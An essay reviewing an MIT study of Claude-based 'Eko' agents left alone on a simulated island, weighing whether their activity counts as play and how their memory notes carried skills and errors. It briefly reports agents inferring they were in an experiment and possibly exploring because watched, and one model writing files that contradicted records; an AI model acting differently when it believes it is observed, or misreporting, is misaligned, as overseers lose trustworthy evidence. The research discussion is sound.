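The first criterion, that the behavior does not help the animal survive, is almost too easy for Eko to meet. An animal has to eat and avoid predators, so it is informative when the animal spends energy on something that serves neither purpose. Eko cannot starve and falls do not harm it, so nothing it does on the island helps it survive. Bowling and replying with a full stop both meet the criterion.

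The third criterion is difficult to apply. A researcher can compare the wrestling of young rats with real fights between adults, but Eko has no adult form, and the coding assistant inside it normally edits software. The nearest comparison would be between how an agent stacks blocks during free exploration and how it stacks them when asked for a tower. The MIT researchers have recordings of both, because they later gave the same agents set tasks, but they do not compare them.

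The island partly met Burghardt's fifth criterion, which his summary of the definition describes as "a relaxed or low-stress setting" (quoted in Weisfeld and Cronin Weisfeld, 2016, *Is Play an Emotion?*). Nothing there threatened the agent, but the setting involved some pressure, because an automatic message prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped. Researchers can check an animal for signs of stress or illness, but it isn't clear what would count as stress in a language model.

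That message also complicates the second criterion. In Burghardt's summary, the animal must begin the behaviour voluntarily, but an agent may be doing what its instructions suggest.

Two of the four signatures, self-made rules and make-believe, are not among Burghardt's five criteria. He discusses make-believe in his book, as Cloos and colleagues point out, but does not require it. Both signatures are typical of human games, and human writing is full of games and symbols, so a model trained on that writing can be expected to do well on them. Eko therefore had its greatest advantage over a turtle on the signatures that the researchers added to Burghardt's criteria.

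Burghardt himself judged that the work meets some of his criteria, which fits this comparison, though *Media Monitor* doesn't specify which ones he meant. If all five are necessary, he didn't go as far as calling the behaviour play.

Other researchers asked for evidence of motivation, and research on animals suggests what that might look like. Wright mentions that rats are especially keen on rough-and-tumble play after a period of isolation. If an animal does more of something after going without it, that is a reason to think it wants to do it.

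The agents in the island study had no other work to choose and couldn't end a session early. A stronger test of whether they were playing would be to give them a real alternative, such as a useful job or permission to stop, and see whether they still went back to their games.

### Play as behaviour and play as experience

Since their claim is only about behaviour, Cloos and colleagues leave open whether an agent experiences enjoyment, absorption or fun.

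The researchers argue that the agents weren't just replaying examples memorised in training, because the island was new to the model and the agents learned things there that they could use later. This is a good argument against simple copying, but it doesn't rule out that the model was applying a general idea of how a curious, playful character behaves, which it could have learned from many stories and descriptions.

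Some accounts of play include pleasure in the definition. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, whom Cloos and colleagues quote, described play as exercising an action purely for "the pleasure of functioning". Burghardt's second criterion is broader, since a behaviour can meet it by being pleasurable, voluntary or done for its own sake. Under his definition, an observer can recognise play without knowing what the animal feels.

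The agents' statements about their feelings don't settle whether they were playing, either. Agent 1 wrote that it wanted to feel the stone forest before the reset, but a model could produce that sentence with or without any feeling behind it. Its model had learned to write from people, many of whom have written about last walks through places they were about to lose, and the agent had also read a persona file with instructions to be human in tone.

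Isola told Wright that he thinks of Eko as "a kind of animal, but an alien animal". The comparison fits the team's method of watching first and classifying afterwards, but it is less helpful for judging whether Eko experiences anything. A researcher who thinks that rats enjoy wrestling can point to their nervous system, which is built much like a human's. Eko most resembles a person in its writing, but it was trained to imitate human writing.

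## Why the agents explored without a goal

The agents may have explored because the researchers had, in effect, asked them to. The persona file described the agents as curious and easily bored, and they received automatic requests to continue.

In the caption to an illustration of agent 9's run, Cloos and colleagues write that they "ask it to be curious and to explore". Later, comparing Eko with earlier agents, they write that it "is not prompted to generate tasks, create, experiment, or play". Both descriptions are accurate, since the persona file mentions exploring and learning but not building or games. In practice, asking for exploration differs little from asking for play, because an agent exploring an island with twelve blocks, a rock and a ring will soon stack and throw things. The persona also says that the agent gets bored easily, which gives it a reason to do something new each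 hour. The persona could therefore account for some of the repetition with variation that the team counts as a sign of play.

Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies exploration in children and AI, raised a similar objection in *MIT Technology Review*. According to RFID世界网's *AI独处30小时会自创游戏* (2026), a Chinese translation of the article, the work impressed her, and she thinks the models may really be playing. But she said the paper can't show this, because the agents' behaviour could also come from trying to follow the prompt and imitate humans.

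Two of the researchers replied in the same article. Cloos conceded that it could all be role-play, but argued that the agents did more than imagine themselves playing, because the play also helped them learn. Isola stressed how much Eko owed to human culture and training, but said it still did things that surprised the team and contributed to its later skill.

Neither reply rules out role-play, but an agent can learn while playing a role. If it throws the rock because a curious character would, new blocks still appear, and its note about them is still true. The objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that the agents learned something in the thirty hours. It matters more to the question of whether agents will explore when nobody has described them as explorers.

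The agents may also have explored because they thought they were being watched. In early runs, before the team sealed off the environment, some agents inferred from the folders around them that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. Sealing the environment removed those clues, but a model alone on an island full of movable objects could still guess that it was in an experiment.

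### Removing the persona

To test how much the persona mattered, Cloos and colleagues ran five more Claude Code agents for thirty hours each without SOUL.md. They also cut the page of instructions down to the location of the folder, the fact that it persists between sessions, and the command for fetching the manual. Nobody told these agents that they were called Eko, were beings living in a world, or loved exploring.

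A model then checked the agents' memory files for the same activities as in the main experiment. The researchers saw no clear difference in the range of things the agents had done. This is the study's best evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that the agents explored only because a file described them as explorers. If that were true, agents without the file should have done much less.

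The five agents still had other prompts. They received both memory files with the usual instructions, which call for techniques and ways to test hypotheses. These instructions give an agent a good reason to run experiments and learn new tricks, but not to lay out a butterfly on the ground. The agents also kept getting the message to continue doing whatever they wanted.

The agents also ran on the same model. If Anthropic's training had already made Claude inclined to act curious, removing a page that described it as curious would change little.

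Five agents are also too few to rule out a fairly large effect. In the main experiment, eight of thirteen agents climbed the Spire, so if the persona makes no difference, about three in five should climb it without the persona. If losing the persona halved an agent's chance of climbing the Spire, one or two of the five would get there on average, but there would still be about a one-in-six chance of seeing three or more. The comparison also covers only the range of activities, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that built one tower from an agent that built towers every hour.

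### The request to continue

The researchers didn't test what happens without the continue message. RFID世界网 notes that Eko often stood still until the message arrived, so it probably has a large effect on how long agents stay active.

One newcomer in the later tests shows how extra time can lead to exploration. Its task was to build as many five-block towers as possible, and it built two, the most that twelve blocks allow. It then tried things it hadn't done yet, such as jumping and throwing, presumably because the control program kept asking it to continue. It declared the goal met and set itself "a fun challenge", which was to build a step up to a low platform and fetch the rock. After putting the rock down, it noticed a new block. It threw the rock to see whether more would appear, and used the extra blocks to bring its total to five towers.

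This agent also had the persona, so its behaviour doesn't separate the persona's effect from the message's. A researcher could separate them by replacing the message with a neutral one, such as the time left in the session, and checking whether agents without the persona still started new projects.

### GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6

Cloos and colleagues repeated the thirty-hour experiment with two other models. Five agents ran on GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and five ran on Kimi K2.6 in Kimi Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All ten had the full instructions and the persona.

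The Codex and Kimi agents took up far fewer activities than the Claude agents. Only one Codex agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded making a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. The Codex agents also spent more of their time than the Claude agents resting or working on their files. The list of activities comes from the agents' own notes, and the Codex agents' notes grew more slowly, so the list could understate what they did, but the session transcripts also show less activity on the island.

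The number of play episodes per run differs less.

| Coding assistant and model | Runs | Play episodes | Episodes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 13 | 495 | 38.1 |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 112 | 22.4 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 5 | 75 | 15.0 |

By this count, the Kimi agents played about 60 percent as often as the Claude agents, and the Codex agents about 40 percent as often. Almost any new project could count as an episode, so an agent could have many episodes without trying many kinds of activity.

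The persona and the continue message are therefore not enough to make an agent explore as widely as the Claude agents did. An agent could also follow the instructions without exploring widely. The researchers asked it to keep its folder "clean and well organized", so a Codex agent that spent an hour tidying its files was following instructions too.

However, the difference may come from the coding assistants rather than the models, because the two changed together. Each assistant has its own standard instructions, tools and settings, which the researchers left unchanged. One assistant's instructions may emphasize finishing quickly and waiting for the user more than another's do. Running Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the same assistant would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

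### Haiku, Sonnet and Opus

Comparing Anthropic's models with each other comes closer to isolating the effect of the model. Cloos and colleagues ran thirteen agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and thirteen on the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5, presumably all in Claude Code. These agents had ten hours on the island, so the researchers compared them with the first ten hours of the Opus 4.7 runs.

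The judge, Claude Opus 5, read three runs at a time, one from each model, in random order and with the models' names removed. It reported only episodes that scored at least 50 out of 100 on one or more of the four signatures of play. The researchers then added up each agent's scores on each signature. Totals rose from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, and Opus 4.7's total was about five times Haiku 4.5's on every signature.

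The scores are sums, so an agent can reach a high total through many simple episodes or fewer elaborate ones. Opus 4.7 is also a later version than the other two, so the comparison doesn't show whether its size or its newer training made the difference.

Some of the gap may come from differences in how well the agents control their bodies. An agent that often fails to pick up a block or get onto a platform can play fewer games. Agent 12, which ran on Opus 4.7, missed one technique and spent thirty hours at ground level. If the Haiku agents had more of this trouble, they would score lower on play even if they were equally inclined to explore.

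A more capable model should also be better at keeping up a persona, so Opus would be expected to score highest even if Yiu's suspicion is right and the agents were acting out their instructions. The team tested agents without the persona only on Opus 4.7. Testing Haiku and Sonnet without it would help, because if the gap between the models stayed about the same, skill at following the persona couldn't be the main reason for the gap.

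### Ideas from human culture

The recordings contain plenty of support for the second half of Yiu's objection, that the agents may be imitating people. According to Wright, one agent called the Spire "my white whale", an allusion to Captain Ahab's quarry in *Moby-Dick*. Agent 2 built what it called a temple, with an obelisk and an altar. Agent 1 turned the ring into a wishing well. When agent 13 managed to put a block on all eleven platforms in one session, it called this a "Grand Slam". Agent 6 challenged itself to reach a height of 30 metres, which is a round number in base ten but has no significance on the island.

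Nothing about a ring and twelve grey blocks suggests a wishing well, so the model must have got ideas like this from its training. Human writing also includes many stories about people alone on islands, who typically explore, build things and keep a record of the days. A model that produces plausible continuations of text could do the same without being told to be curious. This may be why removing the persona made so little difference. The test can't rule out this explanation, because all five agents were trained on the same stories.

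Culture is a weaker explanation for the differences between models. GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Haiku 4.5 also learned from enormous amounts of human writing and presumably know about basketball and constellations, but they did less with the blocks. The cause could be general ability, how each company trained its model after it had learned from text, or, for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, the coding assistant.

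Imitation is also only a starting point. Agent 9 could take the idea of basketball from its training, but it had to learn on the island how hard to throw a block from a given spot to get it through the ring.

### Other agents without tasks

Other researchers have left agents without tasks, though usually with much less to act on than an island offers. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents persistent memory and let them respond to their own earlier output. Across eighteen runs on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, the agents fell into three patterns. Some carried out projects over many cycles, some investigated their own thinking, and others developed ever more elaborate ideas about what they were.

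The pattern depended heavily on the model, and some models followed the same pattern in every run. Similarly, in the island study, changing the model made a more visible difference than removing the persona. Szeider also asked models to assess such behaviour in themselves and in other models, and found stable biases that differed from model to model. Hiding the names of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus from the judge wouldn't remove such a bias.

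A much larger study found little initiative of any kind. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models folders of records from four invented public services, such as city budgeting and hospital staffing. The records contained problems for the agents to find, including overdue reviews and missing data. In each of 1,800 runs of up to fifty steps, the agent got one of three open instructions: "Do what you want", "Explore the environment and decide what to do", or "You have no assigned task".

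The agents read the records in 97 percent of these runs, but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 19 percent. Much of their activity was rereading files. In about a third of the runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. When explicitly asked for a summary, the agents produced something in 86 percent of runs.

The agents in this study could end a run at any time, but in 80 percent of the open-ended runs they continued to the limit without writing any files. An agent that is kept running therefore won't necessarily start a project, which suggests that the continue message alone doesn't explain what the Claude agents did on the island.

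Kozachek and Srivastava found larger differences between models than between instructions. One small model, Gemma-3-12B, never produced anything in the open-ended runs, while another, Apertus-8B, produced something in 90 percent of them. But more than half of Apertus-8B's runs produced only filler, such as a file with a generic greeting, so counting how often an agent makes something can be misleading.

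Most of the ten models were small or fairly old, so the low rates may not hold for current ones. In a later round of 600 runs, the researchers told the agents to look at the files and see what needed doing. Nine of the models worked on a problem in the records in only about 3 percent of their runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had replaced an older Claude model, did so in 87 percent. In 35 percent of its runs, it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. Sonnet 4.5 scored between Haiku and Opus in the island study, so a model with a middling score for play can still show far more initiative than most when given office records.

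The two settings also differ in what an agent can learn by acting. In Kozachek and Srivastava's folders, nothing changed unless the agent changed it, and an agent that reread a file found the same text. On the island, a throw could miss, knock over a tower or produce a new block, and each result gave the agent something else to try. No study has put the same model into both kinds of setting with the same instructions, so it is hard to tell how much of Eko's activity came from being in a world that responds to its actions.

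Researchers can also program an agent to choose its own goal. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025), the agent can take in a person's prompts and feedback, but a fixed step in its cycle requires it to set its own task before it starts work. Eko had no such step, so its agents were also free to do nothing.

None of this explains why thirteen copies of one model, given the same instructions on the same island, did such different things. Some of the variation is chance, because a language model doesn't give the same answer every time. Memory can then build on a small early difference, as agent 12's list of past drawings may have done. *OpenLife* (2026) describes a similar development in six agents on the chat service Discord. The agents came to write more often when nobody had recently messaged than in reply to others, and the content of these unprompted messages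 became easier to tell apart by agent over time. The researchers interpret this as a difference in the agents' concerns and behaviour, not as evidence of stable personalities.

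## How written notes carried skills and errors

Comparing the experienced agents with the newcomers shows that the files helped, but not which notes in them were useful. After thirty hours, an agent had written about routes, objects, programs, monuments and dozens of small tests, and some of its notes were wrong. To find out which notes affected which skills, Cloos and colleagues erased single beliefs from agents' files and tested the agents again.

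### Erasing one belief at a time

The researchers picked one belief from each of three agents and deleted every mention of it from that agent's semantic and episodic memory files. The edited copy and an intact copy each did all four later tasks five times, for 40 runs per agent and 120 in all. The model's weights stayed the same, so a consistent difference between the two copies has to come from the deleted text.

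Deleting every mention of a skill matters because agents record the same skill in several places. An agent that learns to make blocks with the rock may write down the technique, log the discovery, and mention it again in the recipe for a large monument. One leftover sentence could be enough for the copy with the edited notes to recover the skill.

The researchers used the Mann–Whitney U test to check whether two sets of five scores differed by more than chance would explain. The test ranks all ten scores together and calculates how often a random split would separate the two groups at least as well. It is hard to pass with only five runs on each side. A random split can divide ten ranked scores into two groups of five in 252 ways, so even if every run of one copy beats every run of the other, the probability of a split that extreme is 2 in 252, or 0.8 percent. A result falls below the usual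 5 percent threshold only if no more than two of the 25 pairings between an edited and an intact run go against the trend.

| Agent | Erased belief | Task | Intact copy | Edited copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Throwing the rock hard makes new blocks | Many five-block towers | 6 towers | 2 towers |
| 1 | Throwing in mid-jump sends a block higher | Throw a block onto the Spire | 60 seconds | 19 minutes |
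| 1 | The same | Objects on the Spire | Fewer objects | More objects |
| 7 | Towers need throwing, not placing (false) | Tallest tower | Shorter | Taller |

Agent 2's two towers match what the original twelve blocks allow. The edited copy could have rediscovered rock-shattering, as one newcomer did during its hour, but its average suggests that it rarely did.

Agent 1 lost less. Over five attempts, the edited copy took a median of nineteen minutes to land a block on the Spire. A failed attempt counts as worse than a slow one, so at least three attempts must have succeeded. The copy presumably rediscovered the mid-jump throw or found another way to get a block up there. The note saved Agent 1 about eighteen minutes of searching but wasn't essential.

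Erasing the same true note helped agent 1 get more objects onto the Spire. The researchers' explanation is that the copy without the note went back to placing objects by hand, which is slower than throwing but more reliable. The copy that kept the note had an accurate description of a powerful technique and apparently used it where placing by hand works better.

Agent 7 was among the weakest tower builders in its group, even though it knew how to make blocks. It had written that the place command cannot stack blocks reliably and that it should throw them into position instead. The command's unhelpful error messages may have led it to believe this. Without the belief, agent 7 built taller towers. The researchers mention a significant gain only for the tallest tower, although the belief should also make it harder to build many five-block towers. On their project page, Cloos and colleagues write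 that the belief reduced one agent's tower count, presumably agent 7's, by an order of magnitude.

Repairing agent 7 required no retraining. The notes are in English, so a person who knows the island can read them, find the mistake and delete it, which would be much harder with a mistake in a model's weights.

### What the other tasks show

Deleting text that expresses a belief can also do unrelated damage, such as breaking up a set of instructions or removing a useful measurement from the same sentence. If such damage explained the results, the edited copies should have done worse at everything. But Agent 2's scores on the other three tasks, which depend less on extra blocks, did not change. Agent 1 is stronger evidence against this explanation, because two of its scores moved in opposite directions.

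This control has limits. "Unchanged" here means that the difference was not statistically significant, and five runs on each side could be too few to detect a moderate one. The researchers also don't report erasing an unrelated passage of similar length, which would measure the damage from editing directly. But chance is unlikely to explain all four changes. Three agents and four tasks make twelve comparisons, and if no erasure had any effect, fewer than one of the twelve would pass the 5 percent threshold on average.

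The researchers describe editing the two memory files but not the programs that agents had saved in the same folder. If agent 2 still had a program for throwing the rock, it could have used the technique without any note about it. Leftover programs would therefore make the measured effects too small.

The choice of cases is a bigger limit. The five runs show how reliably agent 2's notes lead to about six towers but, as the researchers point out, they don't represent five agents that each learned the technique separately. The researchers also chose agents and beliefs where they had reason to expect an effect. The experiments therefore show that a note can carry a skill or an error, but not how much of the experienced agents' overall advantage came from such notes.

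Notes don't always matter this much. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) describes similar interventions on other agents, which had both raw records of past runs and condensed lessons drawn from them. Altering the raw records lowered performance, but altering or even removing the lessons often made little difference. In a test on web-browsing tasks, changing the lessons' meaning had only a mild effect even on agents that had nothing but lessons.

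Eko's semantic memory file contains condensed lessons, so the contrast needs an explanation. One likely reason is that a lesson about using websites often repeats what a model already knows from training, while a model couldn't learn from training that this particular rock makes blocks. Eko also sees little of its raw records unless it opens the log.

### How agent 12's mistake lasted

Agent 12 measured its jump at two centimetres and recorded in its semantic memory file, in an entry tagged *verified*, that jumping is "useless for climbing real obstacles". A jump actually raises the body more than three hundred times that distance, so the agent probably read its height too soon after sending the command.

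Agent 12 later turned its wrong claim about jumping into advice. It called climbing "a dead end" and wrote, "Don't waste time trying to walk onto mesas", meaning the platforms. One more jump would have corrected the claim, but the advice took away the reason to jump. The agent stayed off the platforms in the later tests too.

Agent 9 had wrongly noted that the rock could not be placed. It corrected the note because it was still trying to get up the Spire and needed something to stand on. Agent 12 had dropped the goal that would have led it to question its note, and after every reset it saw the claim again, tagged *verified*.

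Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, call this pattern self-reinforcing error. In their example, an agent calls an online service several times and gets no answer because of a temporary limit. It stores the conclusion that the service has failed, avoids it from then on, and so never sees that it works again. Their remedy is to store competing explanations side by side, each with a probability. If an explanation has probability *p* and a new observation supports it with strength *d*, the new value is

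1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), up to a maximum of 0.99.

With support of strength 0.5, an explanation at 0.6 therefore rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the observation supports a rival instead, the explanation drops to 0.25. Because of the cap, the agent never treats anything as certain. In tests on long conversations and simulated household tasks, this method had the best average results of those Liao and colleagues compared.

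With such a memory, agent 12 might have kept both "jumps are too weak" and "I read my height too soon", and the second would have been a good reason to jump again. But Eko's instructions already included a *hypothesis* tag, and agent 12 chose *verified* instead. A model that is overconfident in one measurement could just as easily give it a high probability.

The instructions may even have encouraged the prohibition, since they call for a preventive rule with every recorded mistake, and the simplest such rule is to stop doing whatever failed.

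Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, measured how often current models make this kind of error. The study uses 256 invented work situations, such as exporting data, each with a choice between two tools. In a log of past runs, one tool succeeded 80 to 93 percent of the time and the other 50 to 70 percent. In a scripted run, an agent picks the better tool, which fails by chance. A model writes a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then reads the log, the result of that run and the lesson, and chooses a tool for the next run.

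Across eleven models, a fresh session that got the lesson chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when it got an irrelevant note instead. All the evidence in the lesson was already in the log and the last result. When the worse tool had succeeded by luck, the fresh session still chose it only 0.4 percent of the time.

When Nakayashiki changed the instructions for writing lessons to include a reminder to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, the rate fell to 7.5 percent. It fell to 3.1 percent when the model got the same instructions after a success as after a failure and could write that nothing needed to change.

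After reading a lesson from an unlucky failure, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Opus 5.5 is newer than the Opus 4.7 that ran Eko, so repeating the island experiment with it might produce fewer errors like agent 12's. However, Opus 5.5 could compare the lesson with hundreds of logged runs, while agent 12 had only one jump to go on.

### How agent 10 caught a false success

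Agent 10 found the error in its juggling record within the same hour. It had started that hour without knowing how to juggle two blocks. In an earlier attempt, it had thrown them 0.1 seconds apart and caught the first, but the second fell past while it was putting the first down, which took about 0.15 seconds. The agent now wrote a program that threw each block again as soon as it caught it, instead of putting it down.

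The program reported three successful rounds, then ten out of ten. Agent 10 called the method "bulletproof" and logged it. It then tried three blocks without success and built a "Juggler's Monument". After that, it decided to run fifty rounds to see whether a longer test would expose a hidden fault.

According to the program, all fifty rounds succeeded in a total of 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down, so fifty real rounds would take more than two minutes. The agent noticed the contradiction at once and worked out that the program had waited for the blocks to come down before the first catches but not between later rounds. A block stays within reach for about 0.08 seconds after a throw, so the next pickup command grabbed it again. Only the first of the fifty rounds was real, and probably only one of the earlier ten.

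Agent 10 added a 1.4-second pause between rounds and failed on the second, because the first block was still out of reach. With a 2.4-second pause, it completed ten rounds in 30.7 seconds, which fits the time a throw takes. It then corrected both memory files.

In the ten-round test, the program made every catch on its first try. This was a clue that the test differed from the real rounds, where the program usually needed about thirteen tries to catch the first block because it had to keep checking until the block came back down. The agent took the first-try catches as proof that the program was reliable.

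Every pickup the program counted had succeeded, so the count could not reveal the error, but the elapsed time could because Agent 10 knew independently how long a throw takes. Agent 10 also kept acting on its false belief, which gave it more chances to notice a discrepancy, whereas Agent 12's belief led it to avoid the one action that would have proved the belief wrong.

Some agents checked their notes even when nothing had gone wrong. In its seventh hour, agent 1 decided to do nothing for a while and watch the island's clock. The numbers looked implausible, so it timed them and found 62 steps per second where its notes had 600. It then repeated other measurements it had tagged as *verified*, including its walking speed and jump height, and corrected the jump height. Cloos and colleagues don't report how often agents did this, or how many false entries remained in the thirteen sets of files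 at the end.

### Growing files and accumulating errors

The memory files grew throughout the thirty hours, and Cloos and colleagues list limiting their size as an open problem. Agents rarely delete anything, so old errors stay unless an agent happens to revisit them.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how much agents' performance suffers when they keep everything. They studied three agents that save finished tasks and look up similar ones when given a new one. One answers questions about health records by writing code, another plans a car's path, and the third identifies attacks on a computer network. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now old.

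The researchers compared four rules for what to save. With a fixed memory, the agent kept 100 or 180 starting examples and added nothing. Under the other three rules, it saved every result, only those a language model approved, or only those that matched the correct answer closely enough.

| What the agent saved | Health records (% correct) | Driving (% successful) | Network attacks (% correct) |
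|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Results a model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Results that matched the answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

On the first two tasks, agents that saved everything did worse than agents that learned nothing. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to copying. When a new task resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output, including its mistakes. The agent then saves the new output and can copy it on a later task. To isolate the effect, the researchers replaced the driving agent's saved outputs with correct ones. The agent with corrected records did better, and its lead kept growing when it saved everything or relied on a model's approval.

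Deleting records also helped, but only when the results were judged reliably. When Xiong and colleagues checked results against the correct answers and removed records that had repeatedly led to poor ones, accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3 to 67.7 percent. When a language model judged which records to save and which to delete, accuracy fell from 60.7 to 53.1 percent.

Eko has no correct answers to check against, so it is most like an agent whose own model approves what it saves. The island gives feedback because a block either stays on a tower or falls off, but this only helps when Eko tries something whose failure would contradict its notes.

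Deleting a false note may not get rid of the error for good. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent that follows a bad rule could later derive the same rule again from the record of that run, which contains the bad action. This is another reason to remove a belief from Eko's log as well as from its semantic memory file, as the MIT team did.

Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the raw records but not the rules. For each new task, their agent either consults past records directly or writes guidance from them that it discards afterwards. It succeeded 59.9 percent of the time, averaged over three sets of tasks (household chores, online shopping and school science) and three models. Agents that reused raw records succeeded 53.5 percent of the time, and agents that reused stored rules 49.0 percent.

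In a more direct comparison, agents wrote guidance the same way but either kept or discarded it. On household chores, Llama-4-Scout succeeded in 54.7 percent of tasks when it discarded the guidance and 26.7 percent when it kept it. Keeping the guidance did much less harm to Qwen3-Coder-Next, which succeeded in 96.0 percent of tasks when it discarded the guidance and 92.7 percent when it kept it.

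The evidence that errors recur in this way is only correlational. In most of the settings that Wang and colleagues examined, a rule was more likely to be associated with poor results if the agent had written it from runs that used another rule associated with poor results. Difficult tasks could explain the poor results seen with both rules.

Discarding all rules would also discard useful skills. Agent 9 needed many attempts to work out its ten-step route up the Spire, and without the written steps it would have to reconstruct the route from its log, which leaves out coordinates by design. A compromise would be to keep such recipes but treat general prohibitions like agent 12's as temporary.

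Tidying the files does not test the claims in them. *KEEPER* (2026) uses the term self-consistency bias for false claims that survive as a model repeatedly rewrites its own memory. The researchers measure both how many errors persist and how many true facts survive, since a model could remove every error by forgetting everything. When Eko merges two sections on the same topic, it works from its existing sentences, so it can easily repeat an error in neater form.

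### Sharing notes between agents

Different agents recorded different false beliefs, and some apparently recorded none, so Cloos and colleagues suggest that agents share their discoveries and beliefs. Agent 12 is the best example of how sharing could help. The other twelve agents had all recorded how to get onto a platform, so any of their notes would have contradicted Agent 12's claim that climbing is a dead end.

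Other agents' results also give an agent something to compare its own results with. Nakayashiki cites an argument by Zhu and colleagues (2026) that an agent learning only from its own experience has no reference for telling bad luck from a real error. Agent 12 took a rise of two centimetres as a fact about the island, but a dozen reports of successful jumps would have made the reading look faulty.

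If the agents combined their notes by keeping only what most of them wrote, they would remove agent 12's error but could also lose rare discoveries. Only seven of the thirteen agents recorded the mid-jump throw, but the other six hadn't shown that it doesn't work. A shared memory would have to distinguish between what an agent tried without success and what it didn't mention.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when all the agents run on the same model. *KEEPER* cites Tan and colleagues (2025), who found consistent errors across independent samples from language models. If the confusing behaviour of the place command misled several agents in the same way, their agreement would look like confirmation. Comparing notes can reveal only the errors on which agents differ, so errors may seem more idiosyncratic than they are. Including agents that run on other models would help reveal shared errors.

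Sharing could also spread a mistake. A newcomer that read agent 12's advice, tagged *verified*, might never try to climb either. Agents could reduce this risk by sharing what they did along with what they concluded. If a note says "I jumped once at a wall and measured two centimetres", another agent can see how little evidence there is and repeat the test in a few seconds.

If agents read each other's notes from the first hour, they would probably take up similar activities, and the group might make fewer separate discoveries. Letting them explore alone first and pool their notes afterwards would avoid this. Cloos and colleagues have not tested any form of sharing, although their engine would allow it.

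## The throwing technique the designers did not know about

The island's designers had hidden rock-shattering for the agents to find, but they did not know about the mid-jump throw, which was passed on to the later tests in agent 1's notes. A block thrown during a jump takes on part of the body's speed. The designers learned this through the task of throwing a block onto the Spire without climbing anything. A standing agent's hardest throw straight up reaches 19.55 metres, just short of the Spire's top at 20.

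Cloos and colleagues reconstructed agent 1's discovery from its commands and memory files and the positions the island returned, then compared the agent's explanation with the island's code. They chose this case to illustrate scientific reasoning, so it probably shows the agents near their best.

### Agent 1's experiment

Agent 1 measured the standing throw in its fourth hour. In its sixth, it tested how high a block would go if thrown during a jump. It picked up a block, jumped, waited 0.20 seconds and threw straight up at full speed. It had predicted a peak of about 26 metres, roughly the standing throw plus the height of a jump. The block reached 32.24 metres, and the agent wrote, "There's a 6m discrepancy I don't fully understand."

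A wrong starting figure could have caused the gap, so the agent jumped again while holding the block and measured how high both went. The body's position peaked at 9.06 metres and the block's at 12.56. These measurements corrected a height the agent had misremembered, but they didn't explain the extra six metres.

The agent then proposed that the block inherits some of the body's upward speed. A throw on the way up is a poor test of this, because jumping also raises the point of release, and both effects send the block higher. On the way down, the raised release point should still send the block higher, but the body's downward speed should reduce that height if blocks inherit speed. Before trying this, the agent predicted in writing that a throw during the fall would peak lower.

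It repeated the throw with a delay of 0.35 seconds, by which time the body was falling. The block peaked at 16.27 metres, more than three metres lower than in the standing throw.

A single throw is weak evidence, but this result is hard to explain in other ways. If the agent had thrown too late, after the body had landed, the block should have reached about 19.55 metres as usual. The agent saw the block's position only at intervals, so it could have missed the exact top of the arc. But under ordinary gravity, the readings would have had to be more than a second and a half apart to miss it by that much.

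In its seventh hour, agent 1 varied the delay between the jump and the throw. The table also includes the falling throw from the hour before.

| Delay after the jump command (s) | Block's peak (m) | Compared with the standing throw (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 43.95 | 24.40 higher |
| 0.18 | 32.28 | 12.73 higher |
| 0.20 | 30.19 | 10.64 higher |
| 0.22 | 26.25 | 6.70 higher |
| 0.25 | 24.39 | 4.84 higher |
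| 0.35 | 16.27 | 3.28 lower |

The practical lesson was to throw early in the jump. Between 0.10 and 0.18 seconds, each extra hundredth of a second of delay reduced the height the block reached by about a metre and a half. The agent added the measurements to its semantic memory file, but they are less exact than their two decimal places suggest. With the same delay of 0.20 seconds, the block had gone two metres higher in the sixth hour. The recorded delays are also the ones the agent requested, and the true delays could differ slightly.

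After the next reset, the agent read its note and tested whether the gain from jumping would add to the height of a platform. It rebuilt a raised launch platform, predicted a peak of about 54 metres and measured 62.03. Under the rule in the code, the extra starting height does add directly to the peak, so the difference may have come from timing, where an error of five or six hundredths of a second would be enough to cause it.

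### The rule in the code

The island's script sets the velocity of a thrown object by adding three parts:

launch velocity = *s* × (chosen direction) + 6 × (straight up) + 0.35 × (body's velocity)

Here *s* is the speed the agent requests, which the script limits to between 0 and 10 metres per second. The second part is a fixed upward push added to every throw. Agent 1 discovered the third part, which is not subject to the limit on *s*.

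An agent that stands still and throws straight up at full speed launches the block at 10 + 6 = 16 metres per second. If its body is rising at 20 metres per second, the block gains another 0.35 × 20 = 7 and leaves at 23. Height grows with the square of launch speed, so the jump roughly doubles how high the block goes. Under ordinary gravity, it would climb about 27 metres above the release point instead of 13. If the body is falling at 20 metres per second, the block leaves at only 9 and climbs about 4 metres.

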